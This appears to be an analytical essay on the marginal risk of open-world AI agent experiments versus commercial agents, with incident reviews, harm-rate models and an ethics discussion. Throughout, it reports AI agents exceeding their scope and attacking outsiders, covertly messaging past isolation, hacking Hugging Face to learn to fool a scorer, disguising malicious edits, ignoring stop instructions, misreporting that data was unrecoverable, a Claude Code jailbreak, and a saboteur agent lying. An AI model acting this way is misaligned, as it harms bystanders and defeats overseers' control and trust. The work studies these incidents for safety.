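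In 10 of the 122 runs, or about 8%, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) attributes 17 of them to Anthropic's Mythos 5 and the other two to a single run of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The 8% average masks large differences between models. The figures imply that agents took unsanctioned actions in about one in five of Mythos 5's 43 runs, one of GPT-5.6 Sol's 35 runs and none of the 44 runs with other models.

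In the worst incident, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public open-source project. It created several false identities to press a maintainer to accept the code. When someone challenged the code in public, the agent edited its earlier activity to look harmless. The maintainer still refused. AISI has found no resulting harm, but says that in several cases only people's vigilance prevented it.

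AISI's general security monitoring detected unusual traffic on 28 July, three days after the first of these actions. Staff stopped every run within an hour of the alert, but nobody had been watching the agents as they worked. AISI worked with GitHub to remove what the agents had left there and to notify the users the agents had interacted with.

A badly configured prompt partly explains the behaviour. In some runs, it led the agent to conclude that it couldn't solve the challenge without exceeding its scope. But agents also targeted outsiders in runs where they had everything they needed. AISI hadn't told them not to target outsiders, because it hadn't been clear that models with alignment training needed that instruction.

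AISI also admits that it had accepted the risk of open internet access with earlier models and didn't reconsider quickly enough as models improved. The AI Village could make the same mistake, since it regularly adds new models.

AISI now requires staff to justify internet access for each evaluation. It is also adding finer network controls, live monitoring that can block an agent, and checks that each task has a legitimate solution.

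### Commercial agents

In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, founder of the software community SaaStr, was building an app with Replit's coding agent when the agent deleted his live database. He had told it to make no changes without permission. The database held records on about 1,200 executives and nearly as many companies. The agent told him that he couldn't restore the data, but he tried and succeeded. Lemkin described the episode on social media as it happened. Replit's chief executive apologised, and the company began separating customers' test databases from their live ones.

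In February 2026, Summer Yue, who works on AI alignment at Meta, asked her OpenClaw agent to suggest emails for deletion and wait for her approval. It started deleting emails without approval and kept going after she sent messages from her phone telling it to stop. She had to run to the computer it was on. Yue thought the agent had lost her instruction when the software compressed its memory. Village agents can also lose instructions this way.

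In both cases, the person who suffered had chosen to use the agent. This wasn't true for Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer maintainer of the Python charting library Matplotlib. The same month, he rejected code from an OpenClaw agent because the project wanted human contributors. The agent researched his background and published a blog post accusing him of prejudice and insecurity. The agent's anonymous owner later told Shambaugh that it was a social experiment and had run with very little supervision.

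Shambaugh's case counts as commercial use because a private user assembled the agent from available products. But the owner's aim was much like AI Digest's, and the victim was a stranger.

Commercial agents have also done serious damage under human direction. In November 2025, Anthropic disclosed that a group it linked to the Chinese state had used Claude Code to attack about thirty organisations and had broken into a few of them. The attackers tricked the model by claiming to be doing defensive security work. Anthropic detected the campaign itself, banned the accounts and notified the victims. A field experiment run by a known team largely avoids the risk of malicious users, although an outsider could still try to manipulate its agents.

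### OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face

In May 2026, OpenAI was training research models that it did not intend to release. Many of the agents were supposed to work separately and without internet access, but they found a way to exchange messages through a shared store of software packages, and on 26 May one of them reached the internet. OpenAI admits in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) that an internal team saw signs of both the messaging and the internet access in late May. The leaders who dealt with an outage of the package store in early July did not know about the messages. They had the store rebuilt, which happened to erase the messages, and security evaluations resumed.

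In the ExploitGym evaluation, agents try to turn known software vulnerabilities into working attacks. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of its 898 tasks. Agents stuck on these tasks soon set up a new message board. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) count roughly 1,200 agents and more than 70,000 messages and files on the board by 13 July. About 700 of the agents took part in an attack on Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets.

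By then, many of the agents had the answers to their tasks. They had read about the public version of the test and concluded that the scorer would also check how they had obtained each answer. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how to fool this check. OpenAI's version had no such check, so the attack could not have improved their scores.

Some agents recognised that the attack was wrong and refused to join. But over 90% of the 533 agents active on the board during the main phase quickly took part. One agent hesitated over harming real infrastructure, then went ahead when another agent posted "GO".

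The agents reached some of Hugging Face's internal datasets and credentials for several of its services. They also copied private evaluation data into a public dataset and broke into an application that someone was running on Modal, a cloud service. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports no evidence of tampering with the public models. The company had to rebuild systems, replace credentials and bring in forensic specialists. It first tried to analyse the attack with commercial AI models, but their safety filters blocked the requests because they contained real attack data, so staff used an open-weight model instead.

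Hugging Face detected the attack and disclosed it on 16 July without knowing who was responsible. OpenAI's own alarm went off on 19 July. Willison (2026) recounts in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* that OpenAI discovered its role when it asked Hugging Face to revoke some credentials and learned that they had already been revoked.

Some people dismissed the story as a marketing stunt. Willison (2026), in *OpenAI’s accidental cyberattack against Hugging Face is science fiction that happened*, replied that Hugging Face would have had to take part in the stunt. Anyone who believes it was a stunt would also have to explain why OpenAI would publish such an embarrassing list of missed warnings.

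OpenAI already had software that monitors models' written reasoning, but did not run it on these evaluations. The company says the current version of the software would have alerted staff more than a day before the breach. OpenAI now requires this monitoring whenever it trains or evaluates a tool-using model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. For the most severe alerts, staff should pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is a false alarm.

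### Break-ins that nobody had noticed

Two days after OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic began searching 141,006 of its own evaluation runs for anything similar. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes intrusions into three organisations across six runs. The agents were doing exercises in an environment belonging to Irregular, a contractor. Anthropic told them in the prompt that they had no internet access, but they did, because the two companies had misunderstood each other.

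In four of the runs, the fictional target had the same name as a real company. Claude Opus 4.7 broke into the real company's system and reached a database with several hundred rows of live data. It identified the system as real in every run, but this never led it to stop.

In another run, Mythos 5 published a malicious software package, which ran on 15 real systems in the hour or so it was available. One of them belonged to a security company, and the agent used credentials from it to get further into the company's systems. Early in the run, the agent had written that publishing the package would be unacceptable on the real internet. It then persuaded itself that it was in a simulation, partly because the year on the computers was 2026.

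In the third intrusion, an unreleased research model scanned about 9,000 targets and compromised one company's application. It stopped after identifying the target as real. Anthropic is cautiously encouraged that its newest model behaved best, but acknowledges that three cases cannot establish a trend.

By 30 July, Anthropic had reached two organisations, neither of which had noticed the activity. According to Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026), Irregular soon found a similar case in which OpenAI's models had broken into a real website that shared a fictional company's name.

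Anthropic initially considered its incidents closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure. ITPro's *Anthropic resumes model testing after recent cyber incidents* reports that a month later the company also named two alignment problems, motivated reasoning and a willingness to do harm for the sake of a narrow task. The later assessment is more convincing, because the false prompt explains why the agents first mistook real systems for simulated ones but not why Opus 4.7 continued after recognising its mistake.

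Anthropic paused external cyber evaluations of unreleased models, along with some training, according to Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026). It has since announced new rules for outside testers and moved 150 product engineers to work mainly on security.

### How each side reads the contained tests

The usual comparison between field experiments and commercial agents does not cover these tests. But once the agents reached the internet, the tests affected outsiders much as an unplanned field experiment would.

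People who think field experiments add little risk can argue that these incidents are better evidence about missing safeguards than about research. OpenAI found that using ChatGPT's normal software and instructions can reduce agents' tendency to compromise infrastructure during ExploitGym more than a hundredfold. Anthropic says the safeguards on its public models would have blocked what its agents did. The AI Village keeps its models' cyber safeguards on and doesn't ask its agents to break into anything.

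This is a good reason not to expect Village agents to carry out an attack like the one on Hugging Face soon. But it depends heavily on the companies' tests of their own safeguards, and a determined user got around such safeguards in the 2025 espionage campaign. The models themselves are less reassuring, because Opus 4.7 has also been a Village agent, and GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI has released, played a smaller part in the attack on Hugging Face.

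Evaluators wanted to see the most that agents could do, so they removed restrictions, set very hard tasks and left the agents to work on their own. The app experiment and the Village had some of these features too, which critics of experiments can point to. The critics' best example is AISI's test, because the agents were meant to have internet access. But all of the evaluators' tests told the agents to attack something, and most of the agents' harmful actions were more extreme versions of what their task already required. An experiment without such a task lacks an important part of what explains these actions.

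Supporters of open-world study see the incidents as evidence that companies are already learning by accident, and that other people are harmed in the process. Platformer's *A big week for AI denialism*, whose author discloses that his fiancé works at Anthropic, contrasts the Hugging Face incident with earlier alarming behaviour that researchers caught in controlled tests. AISI's experience suggests that the closer observation supporters want requires someone watching live.

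Developers' internal tests belong in the baseline for measuring marginal risk. They make the world more dangerous, but they don't make an additional experiment any safer. AISI's test, by contrast, added risk of its own, because nobody would have approached that maintainer without it.

### Why counting incidents misleads

The table compares how some of these incidents came to light. The operator is whoever was running the agent.

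| Incident | Who noticed first | Time until the operator knew | What the public can read |
|---|---|---|---|
| Village emails, autumn 2025 | AI Digest | Probably weeks | Full transcripts |
| Village email to Pike | Pike | A day or two | Full transcripts |
| AISI's test | AISI | Up to three days | AISI's report |
| Attack on Hugging Face | Hugging Face | About nine days | OpenAI's report and a limited outside investigation |
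| Anthropic's three intrusions | Anthropic | About three months for the earliest | Anthropic's report; it promised one redacted transcript |
| Replit deletion | Lemkin | Almost at once | Lemkin's posts |

Using software and the Village's logs, Willison took only a day to trace the email sent to Pike. Nobody outside Anthropic could have traced its intrusions this way, and even two of the victims had missed them. Anthropic found them by searching its own transcripts, but it started only after OpenAI's disclosure. The Office of Rep. Casar, a US congressman, complained in a letter that nothing suggested Anthropic's own systems would ever have caught the intrusions, which may be too harsh given that Anthropic did find them itself.

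A company that searches its records will also look worse than one that doesn't. Anthropic's search found three intrusions, while a developer that has never looked can truthfully say it knows of none. Counting every disclosure against the company that made it would discourage others from searching.

Whether a commercial agent's accident becomes public depends on who the victim is. Lemkin, Yue and Shambaugh all had audiences that could understand their accounts of what had happened. A small business that loses its customer list might just restore a backup or blame an employee. Commercial agents have probably had many more accidents than have been published, though most may be minor.

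It isn't clear what to count, and the choice of unit could make either side of the comparison look worse. AISI's test produced 19 actions in 10 runs, mostly from one sustained effort by one agent. The attack on Hugging Face could be counted as one incident, as 700 misbehaving agents, or as the more than 17,000 events in Hugging Face's own log. The Village's total is 300 emails, or a few dozen if only those that reached a person count.

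Outside investigations help, but companies have so far set the terms. According to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026), OpenAI asked the investigators to look only at events between 7 and 13 July. That period excluded both the early warnings and the later intrusion into OpenAI's own systems. Wijk and colleagues took no payment and saw more than a thousand unredacted transcripts, but OpenAI could redact non-public information from their account, and they could not query the main model involved.

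Readers discussing *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning* on the forum LessWrong objected that the investigation was not really independent. They also noted that the team had relied largely on GPT-5.6 Sol to read the transcripts, although agents running on the same model had taken part in the attack. In one case, an analysis agent failed to make clear that the behaviour it described was malicious. OpenAI paid for the investigation's AI processing, which cost about $400,000, forty times what the Village reported spending in a month. Even when complete logs are published, people may not be able to afford to have them read.

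METR, where two of the three investigators work, has documented 44 incidents in which major developers' agents defied their users' intentions, escaped test environments or faked results. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that METR wants companies to track such incidents systematically and let independent researchers lead or review investigations of the worst ones. METR also wants those researchers to have access to the models involved and their training data. Anthropic has promised to publish regularly on its models' behaviour, beyond what it reports when it releases them. Neither METR's proposals nor Anthropic's promise would cover the many businesses and private users who run agents on their own and have no comparable arrangement for reporting what goes wrong.

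## How to estimate the risk an experiment adds

Incident reports describe what went wrong but rarely give the number of hours agents ran without trouble, so they are a poor basis for estimating a rate. A simple model at least makes clear which numbers are missing. It is only illustrative, because several of its inputs are guesses:

expected harm = agent-hours × harmful actions per agent-hour × average harm per action

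A harmful action is anything an agent does that leaves someone worse off, from a pointless email to a break-in. The last two terms multiplied together give the average harm per agent-hour, or "hourly harm" for short. If an experiment has no effect on what anyone else does, its expected harm is its marginal risk. Dividing that by the baseline's expected harm gives the experiment's relative risk:

relative risk = (experiment's agent-hours ÷ baseline agent-hours) × (experiment's hourly harm ÷ baseline hourly harm)

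People who point to the huge number of commercial agents are comparing hours of operation, while critics who say that experiments remove restrictions are comparing harm per hour. Both can be right, so whether experiments or commercial agents cause more total harm depends on which ratio, hours or hourly harm, differs from one by the larger factor.

### The AI Village compared with a much larger population

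The Village's 27 agents run for up to 1,080 agent-hours a week. For comparison, about 30,000 agents were working at any one time on Anthropic's most-used internal platform in August 2026, according to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*. This is one of the few published figures that can be converted into agent-hours. If that number held all week, the platform's agents ran for about 5.04 million agent-hours. The Village's hours are about 0.02% of that, so an hour in the Village would have to be about 4,700 times as harmful as an hour on the platform for the two to do the same expected harm.

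But the agents on this platform do research and engineering for Anthropic itself, under Anthropic's own monitoring, so they aren't a commercial deployment. A count of customers' agents would be a better baseline, but the available counts don't include how long the agents run. Infobae's *El plan de Microsoft ya suma 50 millones de agentes IA* (2026) reports that Microsoft's Agent 365, a platform on which organisations manage their agents, had over 50 million agents in November. If each ran for six minutes a week, their total running time would match that of Anthropic's platform, but some may be idle.

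The figures for Codex come closer to a usable count. OpenAI's *Codex is becoming a productivity tool for everyone* (2026) reports more than 5 million weekly users in June. *The Shift to Agentic AI* (Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, 2026) reports that the median OpenAI employee had Codex running for 2.5 hours on 11 June. Employees at the 99th percentile recently averaged about 71 hours a day, equivalent to about three agents running around the clock. Running time was substantially lower outside OpenAI, where the median user ran Codex only intermittently. *OpenAI says 98% of its employees now use Codex agents* (Constantin, 2026) points out that all these figures come from the company that sells the product.

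The table shows how much the result depends on a guess about the average outside user.

| Baseline | Agent-hours per week | Village's share | How many times as harmful a Village hour must be to match |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's internal platform | 5.04 million | 0.02% | 4,700 |
| Codex at 6 minutes per user per week | 0.5 million | 0.2% | 460 |
| Codex at 1 hour per user per week | 5 million | 0.02% | 4,600 |
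| Codex at 2.5 hours per user per day | 87.5 million | 0.001% | 81,000 |

The last row is probably too high, since it assumes every user uses Codex as much as the median OpenAI employee. One hour a week seems a reasonable middle guess, and it happens to give almost the same answer as Anthropic's platform. Codex is only one product, so the whole commercial baseline must be larger. Johnston and colleagues found that Codex's weekly users increased more than fivefold in the first five months of 2026, faster than the Village's agent-hours have grown on average.

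However, an hour of one agent's running time is not equivalent to an hour of another's. Anthropic measured a median turn length of about 45 seconds for Claude Code. At that length, an hour contains about 80 turns, and the user can look at the result after each one.

The comparison can reverse if the baseline includes only similar activity. Suppose the Village's agents spend a whole week writing to strangers. If fewer than one in 4,700 of the baseline's 5.04 million hours go to unsolicited outreach, the Village would spend more hours on it that week than the entire baseline. A share that low is quite possible on a platform for research and engineering.

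### How often agents do something harmful

Anthropic's monitoring figures give some indication of the rate of harmful actions. Software checks every action on the platform before it happens. In August it checked more than a billion decisions and blocked about one in 47,000, or roughly one per 1,050 agent-hours. At that rate, the Village would have about one blocked action a week.

A separate monitor looks for problems afterwards. It flags about 100,000 transcripts a week for further automated review, and about 50 of the most serious cases reach a human. Infobae's *Anthropic plantea tres mediciones para saber qué tan rápido avanza la IA* (2026) gives its flagging rate as one to two cases per 1,000. If this monitor covers the same agents, it flags one transcript per 50 agent-hours and sends one to a human per 100,000 agent-hours. At those rates, the Village would have about 21 flags a week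 and one case sent to a human in nearly two years.

None of these figures is a count of harms. The actions the software blocked never happened, and some may have been harmless anyway. The number of cases that reach a human may partly reflect how many staff have time to read. The most inclusive count is 2,000 times the least inclusive, so a "rate of bad behaviour" is hard to interpret unless its source states exactly what was counted.

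Vijayvargiya, Soni and colleagues (2025), in *OpenAgentSafety*, tried to measure unsafe behaviour directly. They tested agents based on seven models on 356 office-style tasks in a sandbox with a working command line, files, a browser and simulated colleagues. In some tasks, a user or colleague had harmful aims. Other tasks were innocent but had an easy, unsafe shortcut. At the end, a script checked for damage, such as a leaked document, and another language model checked the transcript for unsafe attempts.

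The model that read the transcripts rated the agents' behavior unsafe in 49% to 73% of the tasks where they got far enough to face the danger. The script detected actual damage in about 32% to 52% of those tasks. The two rates differed widely for o3-mini (73% and 32%), partly because agents sometimes attempt something unsafe and fail.

These rates are not hourly, since the team designed the tasks to contain a danger. Converting them takes another number:

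harmful actions per hour = dangerous situations per hour × chance of acting unsafely in one

Suppose an agent has a 50% chance of doing something harmful when it meets such a situation. If it meets one every 100 hours, it does something harmful every 200 hours on average. If it meets one every 10,000 hours, it does so every 20,000 hours. Vijayvargiya and colleagues measured only the chance that an agent does something harmful in such a situation, and only for models that are now old. An experiment like the Village probably also differs from commercial use in how often agents meet such situations, because broad goals and unfamiliar websites may bring them into more situations that nobody planned for.

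Rates per run are also hard to transfer from one setting to another. The UK AI Security Institute found unsanctioned actions against outsiders in about one in 12 of its test runs, while Anthropic searched its own evaluations and found intrusions in about one in 23,500 runs. The institute counted a wider range of actions and had deliberately connected its agents to the internet, so this nearly 2,000-fold difference is weak evidence of which organisation's agents were safer.

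Researchers can roughly estimate the rate of minor harms from the Village's logs. Over two weeks in autumn 2025, four of its agents tried to send about 300 emails. If they ran for four hours each weekday, that was about 160 agent-hours, or almost two attempted emails per agent-hour. The rate in an ordinary week is presumably much lower. Binksmith invites researchers to use the Village's transcripts to count things like how often each agent exaggerates its success, and they could count harmful actions in the same way.

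Commercial agents are harder to study because even their owners may not know what the agents are doing. Shivam's *AI agents go mainstream, but most firms lack proper oversight* summarises a Microsoft report from February 2026 in which 29% of employees admitted to using unsanctioned agents at work. Developers have begun to disclose more about their agents. CNA's *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work* notes that OpenAI has promised regular reports on unexpected or unauthorised behaviour and has published six. Such reports would be much more useful for estimating the risk an experiment adds if they included the number of agent-hours in which the behaviour occurred.

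| Input | Value | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Village agent-hours | Up to 1,080 a week | Calculated from the reported schedule |
| Anthropic's internal agent-hours | About 5 million a week | Company figure, assumed to hold all week |
| Codex agent-hours | 0.5 to 87.5 million a week | Reported users multiplied by guessed hours |
| Village's harmful actions per hour | Unknown overall | Researchers could count them in the transcripts |
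| Commercial agents' harmful actions per hour | Unknown | Monitoring alerts and sandbox tests give only hints |
| Average harm per action | Unknown | May depend mainly on rare, severe cases |

### What a clean record can rule out

Rare, severe harms could account for most of the average harm per hour. Suppose an agent wastes a dollar's worth of someone's time once every 100 hours and does a million dollars of damage once every 10 million hours. The small harms then average one cent an hour and the severe ones ten cents.

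At its present size, the Village runs for about 56,000 agent-hours a year. On these assumptions, a year would produce about 560 small harms and have a 0.6% chance of a severe one. The staff would almost certainly see only small harms, and would underestimate the average harm by a factor of eleven.

A clean record does put a limit on how common severe events can be. If each agent-hour has the same small chance p of a severe event, and the hours are independent, the chance of getting through n hours without one is:

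(1 − p)ⁿ ≈ e^(−pn)

If severe events occur at a rate of p per agent-hour, the chance of seeing none in n agent-hours is about e^(-pn), which falls to 5% when pn is about 3. After n hours without a severe event, the 95% upper bound on the rate is therefore about 3/n. Ten weeks of the Village without a severe event would be 10,800 agent-hours, which excludes only rates above about one per 3,600 agent-hours. At that rate, the Village would have a severe event roughly every three weeks, so this bound is not very reassuring.

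Lowering the bound to one in a million would take 3 million clean agent-hours. The Village would need about 53 years to accumulate that many, while Anthropic's internal platform does so in just over four days. Large deployments therefore provide much better evidence than small experiments that severe events are rare, provided that someone would notice one. Some of Anthropic's intrusions went unnoticed for months, so a record that looks clean may be missing incidents.

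The bound also assumes that the hours are independent, but they aren't when agents share a goal and read one another's messages. Kozobarich describes a Village game in which saboteurs had to avoid detection. Claude Sonnet 4.5 admitted in the chat that it was a saboteur, then denied having said so. Another agent produced the timestamped logs, but by the end of the day the group no longer trusted its own records. Running 27 agents doesn't provide 27 independent tests if one agent can persuade the others of something false.

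If all 27 agents behaved like a single agent, ten weeks would provide only 400 independent hours, and the bound would rise to about one in 130. If the risk depends on the week's goal, there have been only ten trials. The approximation is poor for so few trials, and the exact calculation rules out only a chance above about 26% per goal. The right bound is probably somewhere between these figures and one in 3,600.

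Whether a clean record, one with no severe events, can rule out that a Village hour is 4,700 times as dangerous as an hour of ordinary agent use depends on how often ordinary agents cause such events. If they cause one in 10 million hours, agents 4,700 times as dangerous would cause one about every 2,100 hours, and ten clean weeks would rule that out if the hours were independent. If ordinary agents cause one in 100 million hours, the more dangerous agents would cause one about every 21,000 hours, and even a clean year would not quite rule that out.

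### Models and permissions ahead of the market

The comparison with commercial agents fails when an experiment uses a model or permission that no commercial agent has yet. The baseline for harm from that model or permission may then be near zero, and dividing by it makes the relative risk enormous even if the experiment is small. Adding millions of hours from older agents to the baseline would only hide the problem, because those agents lacked the new ability.

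AI companies do have unreleased models. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reports that Anthropic shared benchmark scores for unreleased models with METR for a review published in November. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thezvi quotes Peter Wildeford as saying that AI companies have internal models more powerful than the public ones. Developers may already have run these models internally for many hours. That experience could show how the models behave at work, but it is weaker evidence of how they would treat strangers on the open internet.

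When the baseline is zero, an experiment's added risk is still its agent-hours multiplied by its harm per agent-hour. That risk may be small, for example in a chess tournament between unreleased models. But the experimenters cannot cite the commercial record as a reason to expect little harm per agent-hour. They need other evidence, and until they have it, they would be wise to run fewer agents for less time.

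How long an experiment adds risk depends on how quickly commercial agents catch up with it. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* puts open models four months behind the best closed ones as of May 2026. This is only a rough guide, since a company might release a finished model within weeks. Commercial agents could take much longer to get the same permissions, because few customers may ever want an agent that has a bank account and chooses its own goals.

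Commercial use of a new model can exceed an experiment's total hours within days of release. An experiment the size of the Village that started four months before release would have run for about 19,000 agent-hours by the release date. If 1% of Codex's users then ran the new model for an hour a week, they would pass that total in less than three days. The hours before release could still be more harmful than later ones, because nobody has had time to prepare defences. A warning would also be most useful during that period, provided the experiment finds the problem without causing serious harm.

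### How much an experiment has to teach

An experiment reduces total harm if its lessons avert more commercial harm than it causes, which means that:

share of baseline harm averted > relative risk

This estimate assumes that the commercial baseline is about as large as Anthropic's internal platform. If a Village hour is as harmful as a commercial hour, a week of the Village has to reduce a week's commercial harm by 0.02% to offset the harm it causes. If a Village hour is 100 times as harmful, the reduction has to be about 2%. If it is 4,700 times as harmful, the Village would have to prevent all commercial harm.

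The longer an experiment's findings reduce commercial harm, the smaller the weekly reduction needed to break even. If a one-week experiment reduces harm for a year, the weekly reduction can be one fifty-second of what would be needed if it lasted only a week. But if a company would have discovered the same problem three months later anyway, only the reduction during those three months counts.

A 0.02% reduction may be harder to achieve than it sounds, because it means averting as much harm as the experiment causes. This is most plausible when the experiment causes very little harm, as with the single app sent through Apple's review.

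Nobody could confirm such a small improvement by watching the total number of harmful actions. Even with perfect records, random variation would hide a 0.02% fall unless about 170 million harmful actions were recorded before the change and a similar number after it. Detecting a 2% fall would take about 17,000 in each period, but other changes in the market could easily produce a difference of that size. It would be more practical to trace a particular lesson to a safeguard that a company added because of it, then count the harmful actions the safeguard stops.

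Side effects can also make an experiment riskier than an estimate based only on its own hours. If the Village inspired ten private copies that would not otherwise have existed, each with the same size and hourly harm, the expected harm would be eleven times as great and the break-even reduction would rise to about 0.24%. If developers used its transcripts to build more capable agents and this raised commercial harm by 0.02%, the Village's added risk would double, assuming its agents cause as much harm per hour as commercial ones. Because the commercial baseline is so large, the Village's net effect on risk probably depends more on what other people do because of it than on what its own agents do.

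## Whether an existing risk justifies adding to it

Several objections to an experiment would remain even if the best available estimate were that it adds only 0.02% to the harm AI agents already do. Others may be adding similar amounts. The people exposed to the experiment may not have agreed to it, and they may not be compensated if it goes wrong. Supporters, in turn, complain that critics seem to tolerate from companies what they condemn in research.

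### Small additions to a growing total

An experiment can add a small percentage to existing harm because the experiment is nearly harmless or because the existing harm is very large. If commercial agents harm 10,000 people a year and an experiment harms two, the experiment adds 0.02%. If the commercial total grows tenfold, the same experiment adds 0.002% but still harms two people.

Each addition also becomes part of the next project's baseline. If a rule let every new project raise the existing risk by up to 1%, the total could double after 70 projects and reach ten times its original level after about 230, yet the researchers on each project could truthfully say that they had added only 1%.

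Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* (1984) devotes a chapter, "Five Mistakes in Moral Mathematics", to reasoning of this kind. The mistakes are crediting each person with a share of what a group does, looking only at the effects of single acts, and ignoring effects because they are unlikely, small or imperceptible. Parfit holds that an act harms people if they would have suffered less without it, which is close to the two-worlds definition of marginal risk. But he denies that an act must be acceptable because the difference it makes is tiny.

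One of his examples is a nuclear engineer who ignores any chance of one in a million or less. A reactor has many components, each of which might have that chance of causing a catastrophe on any given day, and there may be many reactors. Over a million such risks, the chance of at least one catastrophe is about 63%. Similarly, a person who runs one agent for a weekend might reasonably ignore a tiny risk, but tens of thousands of people running OpenClaw cannot all safely ignore it.

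Small effects add up in the same way. Parfit describes a commuter who drives instead of taking the bus and delays a thousand other people by two seconds each. None of them has much to complain about, but together they lose over half an hour, much more than the driver saves. Unsolicited email is similar, since each message takes very little of its recipient's time.

Imperceptible effects are more controversial. Parfit imagines a thousand torturers, each of whom presses a button that makes a thousand victims' pain worse by an amount nobody could notice. Together, they cause severe pain. Parfit concludes that each torturer acts wrongly because they harm the victims as a group, even if none of them harms anyone individually. People's trust that they are talking to a human online might disappear in the same way, with no single AI message making a noticeable difference.

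Another case in the same chapter gives experimenters some support. X tricks a man into drinking a poison that will kill him painfully within minutes. Y can save someone else's life, but only in a way that kills the poisoned man immediately and painlessly. Parfit thinks Y should do it, since the man was about to die anyway and somebody else benefits greatly. Experimenters would be in Y's position if the people they harmed would have suffered the same harm without the experiment, but this is rarely true. Pike would not have received that thank-you note without the Village, even though he may get plenty of other unwanted email.

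Parfit also considers a lone torturer who adds an imperceptible amount to pain that already exists from natural causes. He is inclined to think that this torturer acts wrongly, but acknowledges that many disagree. Someone who excuses the lone torturer might also excuse an experiment whose effects nobody could notice. However, the existing risk from agents comes from many people and companies making choices much like the experimenter's, not from nature, so the experimenter looks more like one of Parfit's thousand torturers.

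Tiny chances of a benefit count too. Parfit defends voting in a US presidential election even if one vote has only a one-in-a-hundred-million chance of changing the result, because the better candidate could benefit two hundred million people. A small chance that an experiment leads developers to fix a common fault could likewise outweigh some wasted minutes. The accumulation of small harms is therefore not a reason to ban experiments. But supporters need to estimate what they are likely to learn from an experiment, because the size of the commercial market alone doesn't justify it.

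### Developers who point to their competitors

AI developers sometimes make a similar argument about one another. Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, which covers catastrophic risks, took effect on 24 February 2026. Under the previous version, Anthropic had committed to reducing its models' risk to an acceptable level regardless of what other developers did. It now argues that if a careful developer paused alone, the least careful ones would set the pace, and the developer that paused could no longer contribute to safety research. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* quotes an executive who saw no sense in unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead".

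Besides competition, Anthropic (2026) gave three reasons for the change: tests often could not establish whether a model had crossed a danger threshold, governments had acted slowly, and one company might be unable to implement the strictest safeguards alone.

The policy defines a marginal risk analysis as an argument that Anthropic's own risks are relatively lower in light of those "unavoidably posed by other AI systems". Anthropic may be unable to avoid these risks alone, but all developers together could avoid them, and each developer could make the same argument about the rest. Parfit's fishermen have the same problem. Each can catch more by ignoring limits, with trivial harm to any other fisherman, but if they all do this, after a few seasons they can no longer feed their children.

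Anthropic has put conditions on the argument. It promises to acknowledge when a model poses a significant risk in absolute terms, even if the marginal risk is limited. If it relies partly on marginal risk to justify going ahead when the industry's total risk is high, it must publish a comparison with competitors, the benefits of continuing, and what it has done to raise public awareness and encourage regulation. If the argument plays a major role, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, must approve the decision. Anthropic kept these conditions in the July 2026 version (3.4). The February version also commits the company to delay development if necessary when it has a clear lead, or when all its main competitors can show that they have contained catastrophic risk.

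Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, point out that a footnote in the earlier policy already allowed Anthropic to lower its safeguards if a competitor was moving ahead without equivalent ones. They think that keeping the old pause commitment along with this footnote would have given the company an incentive to argue that its marginal risk was small even when it wasn't. They prefer the openness of the new version, but worry that other companies will use it as an excuse to weaken their own commitments, which would raise the baseline to which Anthropic compares itself. Engadget's *Anthropic weakens its safety pledge in the wake of the Pentagon's pressure* reports that METR's director, Chris Painter, warned of a related "frog-boiling" effect.

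Anthropic claims that the world might be less safe if it stopped developing AI, because less careful developers would take the lead. Experimenters can't easily use this argument. If AI Digest closed the Village, no competitor would send the Village's emails instead. Experimenters could more easily adopt Anthropic's conditions. A research team that relies on the baseline could also publish its estimate of the absolute risk and ask somebody outside the team to approve the decision.

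### Strangers who never agreed

Binksmith judged the Village's emails by the time they wasted, and by that measure the harm was probably minimal. Willison thinks a person should decide whether to contact a stranger, so he would object even if the emails took no time to read. Binksmith partly conceded the point. He said AI Digest had changed the agents' instructions because Pike had a strong negative experience and other people reacted worse than the staff had predicted, and neither reason has much to do with lost time.

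Willison's principle requires a human to have decided that a particular stranger might want to hear from them. It doesn't require the stranger's consent, which would be unworkable because people write to strangers all the time. Someone who tells an AI to email 500 YouTubers hasn't made that decision about any of them, so the principle also counts against a lot of commercial outreach.

Research raises an additional issue because people generally expect researchers to ask before experimenting on them. In the Village, the agents are the subjects and the recipients are more like bystanders. A University of Zurich team made people the subjects in an experiment on r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people post an opinion and invite others to argue against it.

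### The Zurich experiment

The team spent months posting AI-written comments from several accounts without telling anyone. 404 Media's *Researchers Secretly Ran a Massive, Unauthorized AI Persuasion Experiment on Reddit Users* reports that there were more than a thousand comments. The accounts' personas included a rape victim, a trauma counsellor and a Black man opposed to Black Lives Matter. According to iAfrica, the researchers falsely told the models that the users had given informed consent. The draft results suggested that the AI comments were three to six times as persuasive as human ones, judging by how often people marked their view as changed.

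The moderators told the community about the experiment on 26 April 2025. Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025) reports that the researchers apologised for breaking the forum's rule against AI comments, but argued that the study was crucial because the topic mattered to society, and that disclosure would have made it unfeasible. They had also read every comment before posting it to make sure it wasn't harmful. Willison wanted this kind of human review for the Village's emails, but here it did not satisfy the forum's members.

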